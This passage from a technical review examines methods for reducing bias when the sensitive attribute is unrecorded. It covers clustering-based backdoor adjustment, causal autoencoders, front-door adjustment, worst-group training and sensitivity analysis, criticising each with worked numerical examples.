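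Yang and colleagues take the poor result with random vectors as confirmation that the clusters matter. The last two rows suggest otherwise. Leaving out P(zᵢ) treats all clusters as equally large, which costs very little here, although weighting by P(z) is what defines backdoor adjustment. (It cost more in some of the other tests, up to 44% of the gain.)

Without λᵢ, the sum becomes Σᵢ zᵢ P(zᵢ). This weights each cluster's average by the cluster's size, so it equals the average of all the backgrounds, however the algorithm grouped them. The classifier receives this same average for every photograph, so the clusters can have no effect. Yet this version keeps 72% of the gain for EMOT-Net and 84% for EmotiCon, and between 40% and 85% across all three datasets. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something else, perhaps the extra layer the module adds to the network.

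The choice of test data supports the same conclusion. The CAER-S test images are a random sample of the same collection as the training images, so there is no confounding shift. Without a shift, removing confounding normally makes predictions slightly worse.

### Tissue slides and skin lesions

*The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to detecting the spread of breast cancer in scanned tissue slides. Hospitals stain and scan slides differently, and a classifier may learn those differences. Pereira and colleagues trained a classifier, clustered the slides by its internal features, and then trained a new output stage that also received the cluster centres.

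They tested this on two collections. Camelyon16 mixes slides from two hospitals. In Camelyon17, each test used slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data. ABMIL and DSMIL are standard classifiers that treat a slide as an unordered set of small patches, while the PatchGAT versions also use information about which patches are neighbours. The figures are balanced accuracy:

| Classifier | Camelyon16, without → with clusters | Camelyon17, without → with clusters |
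|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.726 → 0.894 | 0.788 → 0.820 |
| DSMIL | 0.713 → 0.764 | 0.708 → 0.746 |
| PatchGAT-ABMIL | 0.901 → 0.892 | 0.814 → 0.811 |
| PatchGAT-DSMIL | 0.888 → 0.866 | 0.778 → 0.746 |

The clusters helped both standard classifiers, but lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons with classifiers that knew which patches were neighbours. By far the largest gain came on Camelyon16, where nobody had enforced a shift between hospitals. If the method worked by removing hospital differences, one would expect the opposite. (ABMIL's accuracy on Camelyon16 also varied widely between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so part of that gain may be luck.)

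Pereira and colleagues found that, for PatchGAT-ABMIL, one cluster contained only normal slides and the other only slides with tumours. They take this as a sign that the classifier had already filtered out irrelevant variation, but we would also expect it from clustering features that a network learned in order to predict the label. Exact backdoor adjustment for such a "confounder" would be useless. The tumour rate would be 1 in one stratum and 0 in the other for every slide, so every slide would get the same prediction, the overall share of slides with tumours. Their method avoids this only because its attention weights depend on the slide.

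Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, classify close-up photographs of skin lesions. Their network, CausalProto, has one encoder for the lesion and another for artefacts such as ink markings, and a penalty keeps the two sets of features independent. It learns 50 typical artefact patterns, combines the lesion's features with each pattern in turn, and averages the 50 predictions with equal weights. (Jia and colleagues call this the geometric-mean shortcut, but their formula averages the probabilities themselves.) Balanced accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

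| Version | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 73.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| CausalProto | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| CausalProto without averaging | 77.0 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| CausalProto without the independence penalty | 75.2 | 69.0 | 64.0 |

Averaging adds about four points, which is better evidence that it helps than the emotion experiments provide. The reason it helps is still unclear. If the penalty made lesion and artefact features fully independent, P(z | x) would equal P(z), and the adjusted and unadjusted predictions would be the same. So either the penalty leaves some dependence between the features, or averaging helps for a reason unrelated to confounding.

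Jia and colleagues also describe the path they want to block in two incompatible ways. They first give it as the backdoor path Y ← S → X, where S stands for the artefacts. Later, when they introduce the adjustment, they write S → X → Y. This is not a backdoor path between X and Y, because it reaches Y only through X, and its last arrow is the effect they want to estimate. If it were the only path from S to Y, there would be no confounding to adjust for.

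### Do clusters satisfy the backdoor criterion?

The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for anything that X influences, including a cluster that software computes from X. One could argue that the cluster merely measures a cause that existed before the photograph, such as the park where the photographer took it. This argument is somewhat plausible for the emotion data, but much less so for clusters of features that a network has learned from the labels.

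Even then, positivity fails. Each photograph belongs to exactly one cluster, so the data contain no rate for a photograph of a park in the "office" cluster. The adjustment formula requires that rate, so the classifier has to extrapolate it.

In the worked example, suppose an algorithm puts texts that contain the word in one cluster and all other texts in another. A linear model with one weight for the word and one for the cluster can divide the unadjusted difference of 0.34 between them in any way, because the two always occur together. Adjustment keeps only the word's part. A penalty on squared weights splits the difference evenly, which gives an adjusted difference of 0.17, and multiplying the cluster feature by a larger number, as with v, moves the adjusted difference towards zero. The correct answer is 0.10, but the developer cannot determine from the data which multiplier would give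 it.

The clusters also may not correspond to gender or race. K-means groups images by whatever varies most in their features, and Yang and colleagues black out the person, which removes most of the visible evidence of either attribute. Suppose clustering divided the people in the worked example into two equal halves, one 60% men and the other 40% men. If the clusters were otherwise unrelated to the word and the label, adjusting for them would leave about 97% of the confounding in place, by the same arithmetic as for predicted genders. A developer could discover how weakly the clusters track gender by recording the gender of a few hundred people, but could then use those records to adjust directly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary built from images cannot capture confounders that are not visible.

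The best argument for these methods is that they may work as regularization, whatever their causal interpretation. A network that has to give the right diagnosis while its input is combined with 50 different artefact patterns will learn not to rely on any one of them. This resembles data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, and is a sensible way to improve accuracy. Landeiro and Culotta's method also relies on regularization, but it uses the real attribute to determine which weights shrink. Someone who uses clusters for fairness has to show that the gaps between groups became smaller, but the main results of these three papers are overall scores.

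### Inferring a substitute from its effects

Another approach starts with a causal graph and infers the missing variable from the variables it is assumed to influence. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder summarises each person's data as a few numbers, z, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the data from z.

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2022), in *Fairness without the Sensitive Attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, use one to find a substitute for an unrecorded sensitive attribute. An expert first divides the features into those the attribute does not influence, x_c, and its descendants, x_d. For gender in the Adult census data, x_c consists of race, age and native country, while x_d includes education, occupation, working hours and marital status. The encoder and decoder then minimise

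−E[log p(x_d, y | x_c, z)] + λ₁ MMD(q(z), p(z)) + λ₂ HGR(x_c, z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the descendants and the label. The second keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution. HGR is the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of another, so the third term penalises z for repeating information in x_c. z should then capture whatever else explains people's education, jobs and income, including gender.

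Grari and colleagues then train a predictor with an added penalty on the HGR between its predictions and z. They aim for demographic parity or, with a separate penalty for each value of the label, equalized odds. They do not average over z, which backdoor adjustment would require.

On Adult, the ratio between the two genders' rates of positive predictions rose from 29.5% to 83.1%, while accuracy fell slightly. On both Adult and a second dataset, Default, the method was more accurate at nearly every level of fairness than several others that also work without the attribute. A method that used the real attribute did even better.

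Adult is an easy test, however, because the encoder could recover most people's gender from the "relationship" column alone. The advantage over the other methods was larger on Default, where the link between the features and the attribute is less obvious.

The substitute can also contain too much. If race were missing from the data, some of its influence would end up in z. Grari and colleagues prove that this does not undermine fairness, because the HGR between prediction and attribute can't exceed the HGR between prediction and z as long as z contains the attribute. The extra information only lowers accuracy. The guarantee does not apply if z misses part of the attribute, so they advise experts who are unsure about a feature to treat it as a descendant. In eight tests on Adult with features missing or in the wrong group, the method performed at least comparably to its best competitor.

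z is still unsuitable for backdoor adjustment. The encoder takes both the features and the label as input, so z can contain information about the label, as did the clusters that separated tumour slides from normal ones.

### When the attribute is known but other confounders are not

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, deal with the reverse case. They know the sensitive attribute A and treat it as a confounder of a treatment T and an outcome Y, but assume that there are other confounders, Z, which nobody recorded. The features X are noisy measurements of both. Their model, the fair causal variational autoencoder, maximises

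E[log p(x | z, a) + log p(t | z, a) + log p(y | z, a, t) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, a)]

The first three terms reward accurate predictions of a person's features, treatment and outcome. The last two keep the encoder's estimate of z, written q, close to a standard distribution. To estimate a treatment's effect on someone, the model infers likely values of z from that person's features and predicts the outcome with and without the treatment.

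Testing such a model requires knowing what would have happened under the other treatment, so Madras and colleagues simulated treatments and outcomes for real infants from an American health programme. The treatment was child care and home visits, the sensitive attribute was whether the mother was white, and the hidden confounder was birth weight. In a harder version of the test, they also removed head size and weeks of prematurity, the two features most closely related to birth weight. The first number in each cell of the table is the result with those two features, and the second is the result without them. Lower numbers are better throughout.

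| Model | Error in the treatment's effect | Error in the effect of race | Loss from choosing the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 4.51 → 6.03 | 3.28 → 4.30 | 0.37 → 0.81 |
| Causal autoencoder, race as one more feature | 3.80 → 5.46 | 3.04 → 4.19 | 0.21 → 0.59 |
| Fair causal autoencoder | 3.81 → 5.39 | 2.78 → 3.95 | 0.19 → 0.55 |

Modelling the hidden confounder accounts for most of the improvement in the estimated treatment effect, while treating race as a confounder mainly improves the estimated effect of race. The fair model also chose the better treatment about equally often for both groups, with a gap of 3.0 percentage points compared with 4.2 for the ordinary network. But every model's errors grew considerably when the two informative features were removed. Madras and colleagues explain that the method needs at least one measured proxy for every confounder,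 because the effect is not identified without one.

### Why a hidden confounder is not identified

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data leaves only one possible value for it. Without the gender column, the worked example has 310 labelled people among the 500 who use the word and 140 among the 500 who don't. If everyone used the word, the 310 labelled people who already use it would still have the label, but the data don't show how many of the other 500 would, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.81. If nobody used it, the rate could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.64. So the effect of the word could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.67.

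A model that infers a hidden confounder picks one value from this range. It might find two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people use the word and about 73% have the label, and another in which 20% use the word and about 17% have the label. If the word makes no difference within either group, these groups reproduce the observed rates of 0.62 and 0.28 exactly, and the estimated effect of the word is zero. The real genders fit the data equally well but imply an effect of 0.10, and data on more people would not show which grouping is correct.

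An unrecorded confounder such as gender might appear easier to learn from data with more words, because it influences many words at once and leaves them correlated. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) proposes using these correlations in a method called the deconfounder. An analyst fits a model in which the causes, here the words, are independent of one another once a hidden factor is known, and then adjusts for the inferred factor. The argument is that a missing confounder that influenced several words would leave them correlated even when the factor is known, so a model that fits well rules out such a confounder. The method assumes that no confounder influences only one word.

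Critics rejected the argument. *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) points out that any observed data are compatible with the absence of hidden confounding, so no fact about the data can show that a factor has controlled for it. *Comment* (2019), a reply to the same proposal, argues that the causes cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments under study. A factor computed from the words has only one value for each text, as with clusters. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) proves more generally that positivity fails whenever there are enough causes to reveal the confounder. Gender inferred from few words therefore contains errors that leave some confounding, while using many words leaves no comparable men and women.

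### What further assumptions can achieve

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, show what it takes to identify a hidden confounder with a single proxy. The confounder must divide people into a limited number of groups, and three assumptions must hold:

1. Within each hidden group, the proxy is unrelated to the features.
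2. No group's distribution of proxy values is a weighted combination of the other groups' distributions. The proxy therefore needs at least as many values as there are groups.
3. For each group, some combination of features makes membership likely, with a probability of at least η, where η is greater than one half.

They prove that the data then determine each person's probability of belonging to each group, though not which group is which, with an error of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1). The error is zero when η is 1 and grows without limit as η approaches one half. Several unlabelled datasets with different proportions of the hidden groups, plus one labelled dataset, can replace the proxy.

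Prashant and colleagues tested the method on US census data in which one group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. In the most realistic test, they predicted employment, using public insurance and independent living as proxies for disability, the hidden confounder. The method's accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 70.2% for the best alternative. The first assumption probably fails here, since older people are more likely to have public insurance whether or not they are disabled. In two other tests the proxy was artificial, and the method beat ordinary training by 3 points when age was hidden and by 11 points when state of residence was hidden.

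The third assumption conflicts with positivity, which backdoor adjustment needs. Prashant and colleagues can identify the groups best when some features nearly reveal who belongs to which, but positivity requires every combination of features to occur in every group. Their predictor avoids the conflict by weighting each group's prediction by P(z | x), updated for the new population, so a group's prediction gets no weight for combinations that never occur in that group. This suits a developer who only wants accuracy after a shift. But the predictor infers each person's disability status from their other features and uses it in the prediction, which backdoor adjustment is meant to prevent.

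## Can a model be corrected without estimating the attribute at all?

Some methods neither record the sensitive attribute nor infer a substitute for it. Front-door adjustment, another of Pearl's formulas, estimates an effect through an observed mediator and needs no data on the confounder. It is exact when its conditions hold, but few prediction problems meet them. Other methods train a classifier to do better on the people it serves worst. They apply to almost any dataset, but they do not remove confounding, and many work well only if the developer can use attribute labels to choose their settings.

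### Front-door adjustment

Suppose X affects Y, and an unrecorded confounder affects both. Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, give the conditions that a mediator M must meet:

1. M lies on every directed path from X to Y.
2. No backdoor path between X and M is open.
3. X blocks every backdoor path between M and Y.

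M must therefore carry the whole effect of X, and the confounder must not influence M except through X. The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of M on Y, with X as the confounder. The outer sum combines it with the effect of X on M, which has no confounding.

Let X = 1 mean that a CV contains the word from the worked example, and Y = 1 that the applicant gets the job. A screener who does not know the applicant's gender reads the CV and gives it a high or low rating, M. A manager then meets the applicant and sees the rating, but never the CV. Gender influences the wording of the CV and the manager's decision, and nobody has recorded it. For 1,000 applicants, the figures might be these:

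| CV | Rating | Applicants | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | high | 375 | 0.67 |
| With the word | low | 125 | 0.47 |
| Without the word | high | 125 | 0.43 |
| Without the word | low | 375 | 0.23 |

The observed rates are the same as before, 0.62 with the word and 0.28 without it. Half of the CVs contain the word, so the inner sum is (0.67 + 0.43)/2 = 0.55 for a high rating and (0.47 + 0.23)/2 = 0.35 for a low one. The outer sum gives 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50 with the word and 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.40 without it. Backdoor adjustment gave the same rates but required knowing everyone's gender.

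The result depends on the screener not knowing the applicant's gender. If knowing it made the screener 10 percentage points more likely to give men a high rating and 10 points less likely to give women one, the true effect of the word would still be 0.10, but the formula would give 0.18. If the manager also read the CV, the formula would miss any direct effect of the word on the manager.

Most classifiers have no such mediator. The usual candidate is a set of features that a neural network computes from the input. But the input fully determines these features, so positivity fails, as it does for learned clusters.

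### Predicting personality from video

*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines backdoor and front-door adjustment in a system that predicts people's personality traits from videos. The backdoor part uses labels for race, gender and age. For each combination of these, the system stores the average image and sound features of the people who share it. For text, it stores the words whose frequency differs most between groups. The front-door part is for unrecorded influences, such as mood and social background, and its mediator consists of k-means clusters of the training features.

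The researchers removed each part of the method in turn and tested the results on two datasets. CFI-V2 consists of YouTube clips. The other dataset is their own collection of 839 videos of students, labeled for gender and age but not race. Accuracy here is one minus the mean absolute error, and R² is the share of variation in the traits that the predictions explain.

| Version | CFI-V2, accuracy | CFI-V2, R² | Student videos, accuracy |
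|---|---|---|---|
| Both adjustments | 0.9211 | 0.5446 | 0.9290 |
| Front-door only | 0.9165 | 0.5351 | 0.9266 |
| Backdoor only | 0.9160 | 0.5236 | 0.9194 |
| Neither | 0.9147 | 0.5454 | 0.9092 |

On the student videos, the front-door adjustment accounts for most of the gain. On CFI-V2, the gain in accuracy is small, and R² is slightly higher without either adjustment.

The full system also had smaller gaps between groups than nine other systems. On CFI-V2, for example, the gap in average predictions between races was 0.175, compared with 0.183 for the next best system. But Zhu and colleagues give only accuracy measures for the versions with parts removed, so it is unclear which adjustment, if either, narrowed the gaps. When they trained on male students and tested on female ones, their system scored 0.939 and a rival scored 0.906. Adjusting for gender cannot explain that result, because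 training data with only one gender leave nothing to average over.

Their causal graph has an arrow from the unrecorded confounder to the mediator. This breaks the second front-door condition in the same way that a screener knowing the applicant's gender does.

### Reasoning text as the mediator

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, treat this text as a mediator between the query and the answer, with biases from the model's training data as the hidden confounder. For questions that need no outside documents, their method works like this:

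1. Ask the model for nine short outlines of the reasoning, with varying amounts of randomness.
2. Sort the outlines into four clusters and keep the most typical outline from each. A cluster's share of the nine outlines is the estimate of P(r | q), where r is the reasoning and q the query.
3. Give each of the four outlines back to the model along with similar solved examples, and ask three times for better reasoning and an answer. The share of the three attempts that give answer a is the estimate of P(a | r, q).
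4. Choose the answer with the highest Σ_r P(r | q) P(a | r, q).

Li and colleagues treat the query as fixed, so they drop the average over other queries, which is the inner sum in the front-door formula. But that average removes the confounding. Without it, the sum in step 4 is P(a | q), the unadjusted probability of the answer. In the hiring example, the same simplification gives 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.47 = 0.62.

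The front-door conditions are also unlikely to hold. The query is still in the model's input when it produces the answer, so it may affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. Bias can also shape both the reasoning and the answer. *Self-Debias* (2026) describes how later steps in a chain of reasoning tend to rationalise a stereotype that appears early on. Li and colleagues themselves cite research in which subtle cues in a prompt led to plausible but wrong reasoning and lowered accuracy by up to 36%.

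Their method improved many scores. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2022, it answered 61.3% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 54.7% for a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. The solved examples and the second round of reasoning could explain the improvement without any causal adjustment. The tests covered mathematics, common sense, multi-step questions and fact-checking, so they provide no evidence about social bias.

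### When only part of the graph is known

Shah and colleagues apply the front-door formula without a full causal graph. An expert only has to list all the variables that the treatment influences directly. Their software then searches the remaining variables for a set z that passes three statistical tests:

- Once the treatment and z are known, the listed variables say nothing more about the outcome.
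- One part of z is unrelated to the treatment.
- The rest of z is unrelated to the treatment once the listed variables and the first part are known.

If z passes, two versions of the front-door formula that use different sets of variables should give the same answer. Such sets existed in 43 of 100 simple random graphs with ten variables, but in none of the densest graphs with fifteen variables and added hidden confounding.

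In their fairness experiment, the sensitive attribute is the treatment, so they need it for everyone. Only its confounders are unrecorded. They estimated how being above or below 25 affects credit risk, using a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. When they assumed that age directly influences savings, job and number of dependants, the two estimates were 0.0125 and 0.0105. When they left job off this list, the estimates were 0.0084 and −0.0046, and they concluded that the shorter list was wrong. This check is useful, but a wrong list could also produce two similar estimates. The method assumes that age and credit risk have a hidden common cause, but it is not obvious what could cause a person's age. On the Adult dataset, they found no suitable z.

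### Training for the people with the largest errors

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A small group contributes little to the average, so a classifier can serve it badly and still score well. Three earlier methods try to prevent this without using anyone's attributes in the training itself:

- **Distributionally robust optimization (DRO)**, from Hashimoto and colleagues, minimises the worst average loss that any sufficiently large group could have. In a common version, training minimises the average loss of, say, the 20% of people with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least 20% of the data can have a higher average loss than they do.
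- **Adversarial reweighting**, from Lahoti and colleagues, trains two models against each other. One gives more weight to the kinds of people for whom the other has high losses, and the other minimises the weighted loss.
- **Training twice**, from Liu and colleagues, first trains an ordinary classifier, and then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong.

The people with the highest losses may not share a race or gender. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors among 1,000 people, and 50 of those errors are in a minority group of 200. If a method gives extra weight to the 200 people with the highest losses, they will include all 100 misclassified people, 50 of whom belong to the majority. Wrong labels make this worse, because a good classifier will have its highest losses on mislabeled people, and giving them extra weight trains it to reproduce the wrong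 labels. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* raises the same objection, that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases and that outliers can strongly affect such methods.

Even with the right groups, minimising the error of the worst-off group does not remove confounding. Suppose a developer knew everyone's gender in the worked example and minimised the squared error for whichever gender had the larger error. The ordinary predictions, 0.62 with the word and 0.28 without it, have a larger error for men only because men's labels are harder to predict. Training would move the predictions towards the men's rates until the errors were equal, at about 0.673 with the word and 0.386 without it. The difference between these predictions, 0.287, still contains 78% of the confounding.

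In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated data from several sources with different average values of a hidden confounder. Y rose with X within every source, but an ordinary regression on the combined data gave a negative slope. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the labelled group with the highest loss, also gave a negative slope, as did two methods that look for relationships common to all sources. Adding a variable that carried information about the confounder helped.

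### Choosing the settings

Methods that ignore attributes in training often still need them for tuning. Researchers have to decide how much extra weight to give to errors and when to stop training, and they usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set labelled with the attribute.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, measured how much this matters. They compared their own method, MARLA, with 24 others when group labels were available for validation and when they were not. MARLA has four steps:

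1. Train an ordinary network on 80% of the training data.
2. Weight each of the remaining examples in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
3. Find the few directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's scores that depends only on those directions.

Without group labels, they chose settings by accuracy on whichever class the classifier predicted worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, where a group is usually a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men in CelebA.

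| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training twice, no labels | Training twice, labels for settings | MARLA, no labels | MARLA, labels for settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

Without labels, training twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Its results with labels on the first three datasets come from the original paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the drop. A wrong choice can give worse results than using no method. On a registry of heart patients, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, while AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, had 52.7% without labels.

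MARLA lost little accuracy without attribute labels and had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Some of its advantage over ordinary training comes from better handling of rare classes rather than of groups. On CheXpert, retraining the final classifier with balanced classes reached 74.6%, almost as high as MARLA. Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class works when the worst-served group belongs to that class, as it often does in these benchmarks. A developer without attribute labels cannot check whether this holds for their own data.

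Two other methods also reduce the need for labels. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses a deliberately biased model to find likely members of minority groups, then gives them a larger margin in training. In theory, the margin setting should be 1, and in experiments on three datasets, worst-group accuracy was generally highest near that value, so a developer could use 1 without tuning. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns its own division of people into groups and trains a separate classifier for each. It chooses settings by the share of people who do at least as well with their group's classifier as they would with a shared one or another group's. This score needs no attribute labels, but it applies to the learned groups, which may have nothing to do with race or gender.

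Choosing settings with group labels does not guarantee good worst-group accuracy either. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested a training objective that emphasizes high-loss examples without using group labels. It chose the setting with the best worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data, but on test data the mean accuracy was 89.9% and the worst-group accuracy was only 18.5%.

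Small validation sets also make the worst group's score unreliable, because it then depends on very few people. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends choosing settings by overall loss when data are scarce. With many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) got better worst-group test accuracy by choosing settings using the average of the three worst groups.

### Learning from uncertain predictions

In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data without race and sorted its predictions by confidence. Error rates for Black and white defendants differed by at most 13 percentage points where confidence was below 0.6, and by 35 to 37 points where it was above 0.8. Ni and colleagues think the classifier had learned biased labels as if they were facts. If so, giving extra weight to high-loss examples could increase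 the bias by making the model fit those labels more closely.

Reckoner first trains one network on the confident cases and another on the uncertain ones, and adds learned noise to the inputs. In each round, the uncertain network trains briefly on the confident network's predictions. The confident network then mixes some of the uncertain network's weights into its own and trains on the real labels, while the uncertain network returns to its starting weights.

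| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: equalized-odds gap | New Adult: accuracy | New Adult: equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 64.88 | 23.11 | 85.15 | 11.56 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 65.32 | 23.01 | 85.37 | 11.79 |
| Reckoner | 64.92 | 17.47 | 85.35 | 5.83 |
| Reckoner with one network | 64.38 | 17.98 | 85.53 | 4.82 |

The last row is a single network with learned noise and no split by confidence. It beat the full system on both measures on New Adult, a newer version of the Adult census data. On COMPAS it was half a point less fair, well within the variation between runs. The exchange between the two networks therefore explains little of Reckoner's advantage over the other methods.

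### Using complaints

People sometimes complain about decisions they think are biased, and their complaints carry indirect information about the missing attribute. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (Galhotra et al., 2021) uses these complaints and assumes that the people who complain belong to the same disadvantaged group.

Suppose men and women in the worked example also differ in their use of a second word, again by 80% to 20%. The two words correlate at 0.36 across the population, because gender influences both, but at zero among women alone. If two features are related in the full data, whatever else one holds fixed, but unrelated among the people who complained, the hidden attribute probably influences both. The method removes such features and trains a new classifier on the rest. A developer can exempt features such as education, as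 in the method of Okanović and colleagues.

On three datasets, the new classifiers were about as accurate as ones that used every feature, and much fairer. The method found 95% of the affected features in two of the datasets, judged against causal graphs from earlier research. But Galhotra and colleagues simulated the complaints by sampling from members of the disadvantaged group who had received a negative decision, which requires knowing the hidden attribute. Real complaints also come from people outside that group. If only 70% of the people who complained were women, the correlation between the two words would be 0.32, hardly different from 0.36.

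The method reportedly needs more than about 25 complaints. With 25, a standard test would miss a correlation of 0.36 more than half the time, and the method would then treat features as unrelated just because the sample was small. Removing a harmless feature lowers accuracy but does not make the classifier less fair.

This method also removes more than backdoor adjustment does. In the worked example, it would delete the word because gender influences who uses it, so everyone would get the same prediction of 0.45.

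### What an auditor can verify without attribute labels

An auditor can confirm that a classifier does not take race or gender as an input. This is a weak test, since the unadjusted predictor in the worked example passes it. The auditor can also check individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions, but someone must first define "similar". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that enforcing this requirement can itself create disparities between subgroups.

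If the auditor has correct outcomes, the overall error rate limits how badly the classifier can serve a large group. If the classifier is wrong for 2% of people, a group that makes up a fifth of the population cannot have an error rate above 10%. If it is wrong for 10%, the limit rises to 50%, which is little reassurance. The overall selection rate is even less useful for checking demographic parity, because a classifier that selects half of all applicants might have selected every man and no women, or half of each.

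The auditor can also supply the attribute herself by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, much as researchers have done with employers, and counting how often the decision changes. But the CVs of real men and women differ in other ways, so a classifier can do well on this test and still have a large gap between groups, as one of Jung and colleagues' hair-colour classifiers did.

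The auditor needs the attribute for some real people to measure the actual gap between groups. With a random sample of 200 men and 200 women, she can estimate the difference in selection rates to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 770 of each.

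## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete?

Backdoor adjustment can give a wrong answer even when the developer knows everyone's gender, because which variables to adjust for depends on a causal graph that the developer has to assume. Some mistakes in the graph leave confounding in place, and others create an association where none existed.

### Three mistakes in small graphs

The most common worry is a missing confounder. In the worked example, adjusting for gender gives a difference of 0.10 in the label rate between texts with and without the word. Suppose that age influences both the word and the label, so the graph should contain a second backdoor path, X ← age → Y. Among both men and women, 60% of the people who use the word are over 40, compared with 40% of those who don't, and being over 40 raises the label rate by 0.30. Age then accounts for 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 of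 the adjusted difference, and the true effect of the word is 0.04. This error arises even though every recorded gender is correct, and it can't be detected from the data on words, genders and labels.

Adjusting for a common effect, or collider, introduces a different kind of bias. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Half are men, and half of each sex could do the job well. The employer favours both men and able applicants when choosing whom to interview, so the graph is gender → interview ← ability.

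| Applicants | Interviewed | Not interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Able men | 80 | 20 |
| Other men | 40 | 60 |
| Able women | 40 | 60 |
| Other women | 10 | 90 |

Suppose men and women are equally able. Among the people interviewed, however, 67% of the men and 80% of the women are able, because women had to be better to get an interview. Among those not interviewed, 25% of the men and 40% of the women are able. An analyst who adjusts for the interview will wrongly conclude that women are 14 percentage points more likely than men to be able.

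The same thing happens without any adjustment if the employer keeps records only of the people it interviewed. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a way to check ordinary fairness metrics for this problem. The analyst supplies the share of people missing from the data, here 57.5%, and an optimisation procedure calculates how far the metric could be from its value for everyone.

An arrow drawn the wrong way can turn a confounder into a mediator, or the reverse. Suppose a lender wants to know how much unemployment (X) raises the risk of default (Y), and also has records of applicants' health (Z). With the figures from the worked example, the default rate is 0.34 higher for unemployed applicants overall, but only 0.10 higher when they are compared with employed applicants in the same state of health. If poor health causes unemployment, health is a confounder and the effect of unemployment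 is 0.10, but if unemployment causes poor health, health is a mediator and the total effect is 0.34. When each of three variables has a direct link to the other two, there are six ways to draw the arrows without a cycle, and all six fit the data equally well. Data on more applicants would not show which graph is right, though dates showing whether unemployment or poor health came first might.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

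Analysts cannot tell from data whether a graph includes every confounder, so they often ask how strong a missing one would have to be to change their conclusion. This method, called sensitivity analysis, goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In the example above, age would explain the whole difference of 0.10 if the share of people over 40 differed by 33 percentage points instead of 20. Someone who knows the population can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

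Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply the idea to counterfactual fairness. Their main example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and an admission test. In the assumed graph, race influences both scores, and earlier grades influence the test score. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the assumed graph, and calculate how far each student's scores lie above or below the values it predicts.
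2. Train a predictor on these deviations alone. If the graph is right, a change of race would leave them unchanged, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Now suppose that something unrecorded influences both scores, so that the deviations are correlated. The analyst sets a limit, p_max, on the size of this correlation.
4. Refit the model with the correlation that does the most harm within that limit, and work out what each student's scores would have been with a different race.
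5. Give those scores to the predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

A developer can also find the smallest p_max that produces an unacceptable level of unfairness, then ask experts whether that much confounding is likely.

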